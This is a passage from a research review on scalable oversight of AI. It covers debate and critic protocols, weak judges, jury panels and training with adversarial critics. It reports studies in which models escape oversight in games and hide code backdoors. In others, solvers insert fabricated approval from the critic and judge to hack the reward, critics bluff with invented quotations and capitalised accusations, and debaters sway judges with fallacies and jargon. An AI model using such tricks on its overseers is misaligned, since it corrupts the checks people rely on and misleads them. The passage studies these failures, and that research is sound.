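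When the defender also learned, a successful trick soon stopped working and the attacker had to find new ones. No tactic then made up more than 30% of the attacks. The effective number of tactics the attacker used rose from 1.9 to 4.6, which is a clear improvement, but most of the 35 tactics were still rare or absent.

The resulting defenders were safer but fell far short of the guarantee. On one public set of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time before this training and 37.2% afterwards. Training the defender on a fixed collection of attacks reduced the rate only to 50.5%, so it helped to have an attacker that changed during training. The success rate of an automated attacker that planned over several turns of conversation fell less, from 76% to 66%, possibly because the defender had trained only on exchanges of one prompt and one answer.

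### When the opponent is more capable

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, examine how an overseer's chances change as the system it oversees becomes more capable. They had language models play four games, in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They then gave each model an Elo rating for each role. In this system, which comes from chess, the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. A player rated *D* points below an opponent wins with probability

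1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

so a player who is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

The researchers also measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They fitted lines showing how skill in each game rises with general ability, and used these to estimate the overseer's chance of success against a system rated 400 points higher on Chatbot Arena.

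| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify the one hostile player among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

These are not observed win rates. Engels and colleagues also assume that oversight can proceed in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, and they chose the number of stages that gave the best overall chance of success.

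Debate scored so much higher largely because its judge has only two options and would be right half the time by tossing a coin. The judge's 51.7% is hardly better than that. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, the overseer has to find the flaw without an opponent to point it out. Engels and colleagues explain the difference by noting that random players almost never win the other three games. This seems too strong for Mafia, where six players who voted somebody out at random each day would catch the hostile player more than a third of the time, so guessing can't explain the 13.5% there.

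The figure for Backdoor Code depends heavily on the fitted lines. In the games the models played, even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers. The attackers' ratings rose faster with general ability than the overseers', which is why the estimate for a large gap is so low. But the stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and those that worked were no harder for the overseer to spot.

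## Whether the judge can tell a sound objection from a persuasive one

When an opponent finds a flaw in an argument, the judge still has to act on it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, read 24 debates in which their best judge, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic problems, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument, but the judge had ignored it.

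The other 12 debates came from a set of general questions and failed in more varied ways. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater talked the judge into a reading that suited its answer. In two, the judge was inattentive and the dishonest debater drew it towards one part of the question. In another two, the honest debater argued badly. In one, the judge reasoned badly, and the last was impossible to settle without outside information. A better honest debater would have helped in only a few of these.

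### Judges who could not see the evidence

The first experiments mostly tested whether criticism helps people at all. As Elasky and colleagues recount, Saunders and colleagues found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own output was also harder to criticise. McAleese and colleagues followed two years later with CriticGPT, the code critic that sometimes invented bugs.

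Debate did well in experiments where the judge lacked some of the facts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the wrong answer in only 161 of 953 cases across debate and consultancy, and they outperformed model judges under every set of rules.

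An opponent helps here because it can quote passages that a consultant leaves out. If a consultant shows the judge no evidence against its answer, there may be none, or the consultant may be hiding it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues found that 52% of the mistakes in consultancies involved judges who had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Most of the wrong verdicts that remained in Khan and colleagues' debates came from honest debaters who chose poor quotations. Likewise, in 46% of the debates that went wrong, Michael and colleagues judged that the honest side could have made better use of the story.

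Debate helped much less when the judge already had all the information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested weak judges on mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains over consultancy than in the story experiments. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. So some of the early success probably came from giving the judge evidence it lacked. A judge needs little skill to recognise a quotation that contradicts a claim, but much more to follow a disputed proof.

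Overseers of AI will face both missing information and information they can't evaluate. When a model has read ten thousand pages of logs that its supervisor hasn't, an opponent with the same logs can quote the relevant passages. But if the supervisor can see a whole program and still can't tell whether it works, the opponent has no unseen evidence to quote.

### When a critic improves the verdict

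Elasky and colleagues studied this harder case. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. The same model, acting as a critic, reads the solution and records whether it agrees. Both then write speeches simultaneously for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. They compare this with open consultancy, in which the consultant defends its own solution. This is a fairer baseline than assigning the consultant a side, which it may think is false.

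The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A computer can check the answers to both. The judges were often far weaker than the models they judged. For instance, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles on its own and judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5%.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that approves everything. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 70% accurate but has caught no errors. F1 is calculated separately for right and wrong solutions, as

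2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The judge that accepts everything scores 0.82 on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that accepts 63 of the 70 right solutions and rejects 18 of the 30 wrong ones is 81% accurate, and its macro-F1 is 0.76.

The table gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in percentage points. The last two columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own when its verdict was correct.

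| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked (consultancy) | Judge checked (debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

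The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. The gain for the larger Qwen pair falls by half, to 7.3 points, under a simpler prompt, mainly because the judge then does better without a critic. This is why the range is roughly 7 to 16 points. On the programming problems, the judge still did worse with a second independent consultant than with debate, so the benefit of debate there doesn't come only from giving the judge more to read.

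Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at classifying solutions. People usually argue for critics on different grounds, that checking is easier than solving. Every model in the experiment was better at checking, solving 60–74% of problems but correctly classifying 76–91% of solutions. Since this was also true in the two pairings that gained nothing, it doesn't explain why debate helped only in some pairings.

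The judge also had to test the critic's objections itself. If a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, the judge can trace what the program does with an empty list, or it can note the disagreement and weigh one speaker against the other. The smaller gpt-oss model mostly weighed the speakers instead of testing the objections.

Elasky and colleagues call this two-part condition a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from only five pairings. Both parts held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so these results don't show what would happen with a strong critic and a lazy judge, or with a weak critic and a diligent judge. The three successful pairings also involved the most capable models, which may have contributed to their success in some other way.

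A more basic limit of the experiment is that the critic had no reason to mislead the judge, and a judge is useful only when the critic is trying to mislead it. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so using the critic's verdicts without a judge would have produced nearly the same labels. When the critic erred, it mostly approved bad solutions and seldom made up objections to good ones. The experiment therefore shows that a weaker judge can take good advice, but whether the same judge would reject bad advice from an equally fluent critic is still unknown. A judge that checks for itself presumably has a better chance.

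In 94–99% of cases where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. When the aim is to label answers, a single critique therefore works nearly as well as a full debate and takes less computation. Training may be different, because Kenton and colleagues found that when they weakened the judge during training, letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the loss.

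### When people read the debate

Carro and colleagues used factual questions, on which a judge may already hold a mistaken belief. Someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, for example, will probably also think US policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research rather than limiting an existing market. Participants chose between two such statements, read a debate with three turns per side, and chose again.

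The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% favors debate, but less strongly than it may appear. The group that read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, and the consultancy group started 10 points higher. Some of the rise could come from people who lost confidence in a wrong hunch and then guessed again. The two groups ended about 9 points apart, a gap that could well be due to chance, since the percentages suggest that each group had only 80 to 90 people.

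Better support comes from people's ratings of their own confidence. Of those who read debates alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An overseer could use the confident verdicts and send the rest for further review, although raising the threshold to 85 left only 27.6% of the verdicts.

Model judges were less predictable. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges usually answered correctly before reading the debates, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued against itself. They didn't need its eloquent case for the truth, and its equally eloquent case for the falsehood could mislead them.

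Carro and colleagues also assigned beliefs to some model judges before the debate. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before reading the debate to 8.1% afterward. When it was told to hold the true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. In both cases, the debate seems to have reinforced the belief it was assigned. Some of this may be instruction-following, because the prompt also told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same false beliefs, corrected itself more often, and its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

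The debaters scored higher than all the judges on standard tests, but only slightly higher than the commercial models. The poor results for Claude Sonnet 4 may therefore be weak evidence about how a judge far behind the debaters would perform. Gemma was far behind them, and its results were even worse.

### How style moves a verdict

Carro and colleagues gave both sides the same model and the same instructions. A debater in training would look for an edge, and one place to look is in how people read. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four ways of getting one:

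- anchoring, which puts favourable information early so that it colours what follows
- verbosity, which adds length and an extra supporting reason
- fallacies, such as false dilemmas and straw men
- jargon, which makes an ordinary point sound expert.

Their debates were about four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of the four devices, choosing the honest side as often as the dishonest one. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the person they thought was guilty, earning a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

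The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). People chose the first speaker's suspect 67% of the time when the first speaker used a device, and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. The 8.6 points are about half of that difference because they represent the effect of one side's device compared with a debate in which neither side uses any.

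The four devices had estimated individual effects ranging from 7.1 points (fallacies) to 11.1 points (verbosity), but none of these estimates is statistically significant. So there is decent evidence that style matters, but little evidence about which device matters most.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges towards the side with the device and swayed none away from it, and otherwise generated another. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of tricks that had already worked on a model, not of rhetoric in general. This is arguably the right thing to measure for AI oversight, since training against a model judge would select tricks in much the same way. The result also means that tricks selected for their effect on models also work on people to some extent.

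Another point in debate's favour is that the 8.6 points measure only the effect of rhetorical tricks that go unanswered. When the researchers rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's exactly as they were, so nobody in these debates pointed out a false dilemma or needless jargon. An opponent with an incentive to expose errors would also have an incentive to expose such tricks, but the experiment gave it no opportunity.

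It is less clear that readers would spot the tricks without help. Only 30% correctly said which side had used a device, and 11% could name it. Those who identified the side voted for it less often than the others did (48% against 63%). But they identified it after giving their verdict, so some may just have named the side they had already rejected.

Readers were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap could come from speaking order or from the first two stories being easier. The two figures average 52%, so these readers did barely better than chance.

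That result is compatible with the 57.6% that Carro and colleagues found, because a debate can bring people closer to the truth on average and still let a skilled liar sway some verdicts. Carro and colleagues measured whether people know more after reading a debate than before. Liu and colleagues measured whether something other than the truth also affects the verdict. They didn't ask for an opinion beforehand and had no consultancy group, so they could not have detected the kind of improvement that Carro and colleagues measured.

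As a rough illustration, suppose that a debate raises a judge's accuracy to 58% when both sides argue plainly, and that a persuasive device shifts accuracy by 9 points in favor of the side using it. If only the dishonest side uses the device, accuracy falls to 49% and the benefit of the debate is gone. If only the honest side uses it, accuracy rises to 67%. If both use it and the effects cancel, accuracy stays at 58%. The result therefore depends on whether honest debaters can use every device that dishonest ones can. Both can use length and jargon. A fallacy is probably more useful to the side without a good argument, and training an honest debater to use fallacies would hardly count as a success.

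Liu and colleagues found one difference that could suggest a remedy. Among people who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on matters such as motive or opportunity. Focusing on physical evidence may make readers more careful, or careful readers may be more likely to focus on it. Instructing judges to focus on physical evidence would be an easy way to settle the question, but no one has yet tried it in this setting.

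Model judges have similar weaknesses. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, changed its preference 32% of the time when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order, compared with 12–15% for the much stronger MiniMax models. Bias towards answers padded with empty text fell from 55% to about 13%. Better judges are harder to fool in these ways, but a debater looking for a weakness can still find one.

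### Panels of judges

A court that distrusts a single judge can use a jury, and the Condorcet jury theorem gives the mathematical case for doing so. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei) applies the theorem to panels of expert reviewers. If every member is more likely to be right than wrong and they err independently, adding members makes the majority vote more accurate. When such members are each right 60% of the time, the majority vote is right 65% of the time on a panel of three, 71% on a panel of seven, and about 98% on a panel of 101.

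By the same theorem, a larger panel does worse when each member is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of a three-member panel is right 35% of the time, and the majority of a seven-member panel 29%. Judges who are right more than half the time overall can still fall below half on one kind of question, and a debater looking for their blind spots will choose that kind. UK AISI and Anthropic have both identified systematic human error as a weak point of debate, according to the forum post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

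Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), as Carro and colleagues describe it, that a diverse jury might prevent judge hacking, but that a bigger jury would not help if its members share a bias. Carro and colleagues tested this with both people and models.

When the researchers combined people's individual verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 65.3%, a few points better than single judges. Group discussion did not improve accuracy. People who read a debate and then discussed it in a small group were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after.

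Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of panels of models, and going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. The experiment's design partly explains this. The researchers planted a true belief in some judges and a false one in the others, and gave the false belief a majority of one in half of the panels. If judges mostly stick to what they were told, a majority vote will be right about half the time, and it was (53.8% with three judges and 56.3% with seven). This is a fair test of what happens when most of a panel shares an error, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens.

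Discussion among copies of the same model was harmful. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. It fell most, from 92.6% to 81.9%, on panels where most judges had started with the true belief. When no consensus was required, judges in the minority still tended to give in. Those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong (26% against 18%), even though they had reported more confidence.

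Panels of different models did better. With three judges, the minority switched to the majority's answer 19% of the time when it was right and 26% when it was wrong. With seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges on these panels also had different personas, so it is not clear whether the variety of models or of personas caused the improvement.

Other experiments suggest that different models' errors overlap more than one would hope. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models on judging whether a student's answer was correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of the ten possible three-judge juries drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time. The judges were given the correct answer, which makes the task much easier than judging a debate, and at this level of accuracy nearly all of them got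 the same items wrong. Having the judges debate each other lowered their accuracy.

The reason lies in a formula that Laddha and colleagues give for the variance of a panel's error. With *K* judges whose errors have correlation *ρ*, this variance is proportional to

(1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) / *K*.

If the judges are independent, *ρ* = 0 and the variance shrinks to 1/*K* of its original size. For any *ρ*, *K* judges are worth *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made of one Qwen3 model, and of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax juries. At 0.95, seven judges are worth 1.04 independent ones. At 0.7, they are worth 1.35, and adding more copies would never bring the total to 1.5. Juries that mixed model families were also less accurate than independence would predict.

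*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern among larger models. In 82 of 83 cases where a decision model called Jev was confident and wrong, the median verdict of three stronger language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, matched Jev's wrong answer. None of the juries in the paper reliably beat the best single judge. Some of the 82 may be mistakes in the reference answers, since Jev and the median verdict both contradicted them. But if even half are real errors by the models, a second opinion from another company's model is a much weaker check than it appears.

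People seem to make better juries because their mistakes differ more, at least on questions like those of Carro and colleagues. That does not help much with RLAIF, which needs many thousands of verdicts. It may be easier to get variety by changing what the judge sees. The forum post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* improves on the 2018 experiment in which debaters revealed pixels of an image. A single judge looked at many random selections of pixels, and the researchers combined its verdicts. Debate barely did better than this method, although its performance held steady as the debaters became more capable, while consultancy got worse.

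### Dropping the contest

If the judge is the weak point, another option is to rely on it less. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two debaters with two experts who try to agree, using a procedure similar to one mediators use. Each expert starts with its own answer. In every turn, each reads the other's argument, identifies the "crux" (the premise or step on which they differ), and decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives a verdict.

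Jiang and colleagues tested debate and disagreement resolution on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science. On each question, two expert models had independently given different answers, one of which was right. The expert pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, which got about 20% of the questions right on their own. On average, they got 49.2% right with debate and 62.1% with disagreement resolution, a gain of 12.9 points. Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set.

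The gap between disagreement resolution and debate reflects debate's poor result more than disagreement resolution's strength. In each case one of the two experts was right, so a judge choosing at random would score 50%, and these judges did no better than that with debate. They scored 57.0% when they read only independent arguments from the two experts, who never saw each other's work. Disagreement resolution improved on that by about 5 points, but the gain varied a lot between pairs. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 gained 13 points over independent arguments, while GPT-4o and Claude lost about 3.

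A judge who ignored the arguments and always believed the stronger model would have done even better, scoring 64.6%. On every set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right more often than GPT-4o, and Kimi K2 was right more often than GLM-4.6. The judge would need to know which model is stronger, but a short test on questions with known answers would usually show this.

The judge had almost no effect on the result. The experts reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. So nearly all of the 38% of verdicts that were wrong must have come from experts agreeing on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. In each such case, one expert started with the right answer and was persuaded to change it.

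The experts' stated confidence would not have helped the judge spot wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues converted "high" confidence to 0.75 and scored each report by its squared distance from the outcome (1 if the expert's answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). An expert that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 on its right answers and 0.56 on its wrong ones. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it almost always reported high confidence, whether its answer was right or wrong.

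The advantage over debate also depended on how weak the judge was. With GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost to it by about 3 points for stronger ones. Judges who could follow the argument apparently learned something from watching the two sides disagree, which they missed when the experts reached an early consensus.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts are honest, and say that a dishonest expert would defeat either method. The two methods would fail somewhat differently, though. In a debate, an honest opponent keeps objecting to the end, so the judge at least hears the objection. In disagreement resolution, a liar who persuades the other expert faces no further check, because the judge accepts whatever they agree on.

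## What happens when both sides are trained to win

Most debaters in the experiments on judges followed prompts and weren't rewarded for winning, so they couldn't learn what their judge tends to fall for. Elasky and colleagues also left training out of their study of critics. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Training reinforces whatever persuades the judge, so a model learns to bluff if bluffs win as many votes as sound objections.

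Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, showed for the first time that training both sides to win can help a judge. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to debate short stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after the training. Training a lone consultant to be persuasive brought no such improvement.

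Arnesen and colleagues had to retrain the judge first, though, because an unmodified GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant was defending the right answer only half the time. They retrained it on verdicts that people had given in earlier experiments. They also told each debater which answer to defend, so they could not test whether debate improves the answers a model chooses for itself. Kenton and colleagues tested that two years later.

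### What a right answer is worth

Suppose a model attempts 100 maths problems and solves 70. The judge accepts 63 of the 70 correct solutions (90%) and 12 of the 30 wrong ones (40%). If each accepted solution earns a reward of 1, a correct solution earns 0.5 more on average than a wrong one, so training will tend to improve the model's mathematics.

But the model can also earn more by making its wrong solutions more convincing. Suppose it adopts a confident style and the judge now accepts 69 of the right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96, although the model solves no more problems than before. A right solution now earns only 0.09 more than a wrong one on average, so the model has little to gain from getting better at mathematics.

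A critic can cause the same problem by learning to make every solution look wrong. The judge then rejects almost everything, and a right solution again earns hardly more than a wrong one. When the critic objects to every solution, the value of being right is *p* − *q*, where, as before, *p* is the judge's chance of upholding a sound objection and *q* is its chance of upholding an unsound one. The solver gains when *p* falls and the critic gains when *q* rises, and either change shrinks the difference.

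Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts *A* right solutions and *C* wrong ones, and rejects *B* wrong solutions and *D* right ones, the coefficient is

(*AB* − *CD*) / √((*A* + *C*)(*A* + *D*)(*B* + *C*)(*B* + *D*)).

In the example, the coefficient falls from 0.53 to 0.20 while the reward rises. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling coefficient as the sign of reward hacking.

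### Training with and without a critic

The model that played both solver and critic came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems, which resembled those in a US competition for strong school students. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

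Each training step works on either the solver's turn or the critic's. In a solver step, the model writes several solutions to the same problem and one critique of each. The judge votes on each solution-critique pair, and training makes the solutions with more votes more likely. In a critic step, the solution stays fixed and the model writes several critiques of it. Each player can reason privately at length, but the judge and the other player see only the final text.

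Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's reliability declined steadily. The solver had learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did later. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

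In one problem, a boss brings nine numbered letters in order during the day and puts each on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types whichever letter is on top, and has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? The right answer is 704, which allows for the secretary typing letter 9 before lunch and for the boss bringing it later in the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. Each of the other seven letters is then either typed already or still waiting, so it answered 2⁷ = 128. It filled much of the rest of its text with made-up approval from the critic and the judge. The real judge retraced the argument, accepted the same assumption and ruled the answer correct.

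This behaviour did not develop with a critic. The judge kept reasoning through the solutions step by step and stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. A comparison run that rewarded the model for matching the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the run without a critic and the run trained on true answers.

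The two-point difference is the less certain part of this result. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They also pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and had only one run with the true answers. The stability is more useful in practice, because a developer training without a critic would need the true answers to stop at the peak, and with those answers would not need a judge.

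Simpler changes did not achieve this. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the solver learned to hack the judge faster than before. Making the solver write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell rapidly. Debate also had drawbacks, since only half of the training went to the solver and the researchers had to cut the learning rate by a factor of four to keep training stable.

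The rewards also influenced the models' behavior more than the prompts did. Most of the critics were instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training they often did. By the end they rarely conceded, and they behaved just like critics whose prompt had told them to attack. In another experiment, the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. After about 20% of training, the solver was ignoring this and solving the problems properly, since that won more votes. This is somewhat encouraging, but a prompt is much easier to override than a habit the model has already learned. The critics' results also mean that telling a critic to be honest won't keep it honest if it is rewarded for objecting.

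### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer work out most problems for itself, so it had to rely on what the players told it.

The critic responded by bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and put its accusations in bold and capital letters. It easily swayed the weakened judge. That judge was still more reliable with the critic than without one, but much less reliable than the normal judge in the same kind of debate.

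Once the solver could reply to the critic, however, training with the weakened judge produced a solver nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and no replies. The weakened judge went back to discussing the mathematics, even though the solver's replies were also full of capital letters and accusations. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, allowing replies had made no difference, presumably because there was little damage to repair.

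The solver can use a reply to expose a false quotation, so the critic now takes a risk by using one. The reply therefore acts as a second adversarial check, on the critic's own check. But the players' conduct did not improve, and Kenton and colleagues say that neither the critiques nor the replies were what they had hoped for.

### What the word limits do

Kenton and colleagues report in a post about their experiment that when the critic had no word limit, it came to dominate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The arithmetic above predicts this, because a solver that loses almost every contest, right or wrong, gets hardly any information about which of its solutions were right. The researchers now think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the designer restricts the players.

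The limit applies only to what the judge reads from the critic, and from the solver if it replies. It doesn't apply to the original solution or anyone's private reasoning. A short critique is enough when an error is in one place. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression and took it from a boundary. The critic pointed out, in well under 100 words, that the underlying equation has only one real solution there instead of the required three. The judge checked the claim and ruled against the solver.

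Other errors take longer to explain. The judge rules only on whether the final answer is correct, so a critic who finds a faulty step may still have to show that the answer changes, which can mean solving the problem again. Kenton and colleagues worry that a word limit keeps the critic from explaining subtle flaws. Their experiments don't measure this effect, since runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar accuracy and the runs without a limit failed for a different reason. But at 150 words the critic was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, so it may not be possible to raise the limit much further with this judge.

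The critic also seems better at classifying solutions than at persuading the judge. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the solutions fixed and trained the critic on the true answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's votes may have been too random to learn from, or the judge may seldom have changed its verdict. Either way, a critic that can identify correct solutions may still learn to bluff if that wins votes more easily.

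Kenton and colleagues are not very concerned about lying in itself. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty, and after training they discard the critic's text and keep only the solver's first answer. On this view, false objections are tolerable if they force the solver to write solutions that survive them. But a critic that writes in capital letters and demands a verdict isn't testing the solution in that way, and the researchers concede that this behaviour does not inspire confidence.

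### A critic that learned to bluff

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on maths problems at about the same time, with less reassuring results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues started with a model that could already solve most of their problems and judge solutions well. They limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly 600 words), which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement. If most solutions are right, there are few real errors to find, and a critic trained to win votes has to invent some. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a model that still had a lot to learn in both roles.

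Another possible explanation is that the rules of the game favor the critic. It earns nothing by agreeing, and it reads the solution before choosing its attack, whereas the solver has to write something that will withstand any attack. Kenton and colleagues attribute their own critic's advantage to this order of play. Their critic also dominated until they limited its text, so harder problems alone were not enough to prevent hacking. The two studies differ in their models, problems and restrictions, so they can't show how much each difference matters.

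A solver can improve even while the judge gets worse. Suppose a harsh critic leaves the judge accepting only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The solver still gets 0.15 more reward on average for a right solution than for a wrong one. It can learn from the verdicts as long as they favour right answers on average. But a developer who used the verdicts directly, for example to decide which answers to release, would reject most of the right ones.

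### Whether the critic has to learn

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that did not learn during training. These did no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse, so the researchers concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. A 2026 experiment by Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, suggests otherwise.

Its researchers didn't train anything. They had a model write many answers, let the judge score them, and selected those with high scores, which is a cheap way to see where training might lead. If a pool holds *N* answers, the one ranked *k*th from the bottom is the best of *n* random draws with probability

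(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

The judge's favourite of 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being picked in one random draw, and an 18% chance of being picked as the best of ten draws. The researchers selected critiques the same way, but favoured those that lowered the solution's score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides, and the main judge was a smaller open model. Each question had 50 solutions, with 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This cost about $500 per question, so they used only 28 questions.

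On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and letting the solver reply raised accuracy further. On visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. On proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics, adding a critic helped, but letting the solver reply made results worse, and giving the solver more room to think worked better than debate.

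In all of these tasks, the most damaging critiques, selected by their effect on the judge, were about as useful as ordinary ones. The experiment had so few questions that it could have missed a small benefit. On some programming problems, the selected critiques were more helpful because they were more likely to contain a worked counterexample.

Arcadia Alignment's published counterexample shows how hard it is to separate substance from persuasion. A program had to compute how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. One critique tested several small cases, found no mismatch and left the judge 59% in favour of the program. A stronger critique used the case of two arms of length 1, where the program's formula gives 6, and gave the true answer as 4. The judge's support for the program fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the first step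 always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The program was wrong, so the verdict was correct, but it was based on a wrong calculation.

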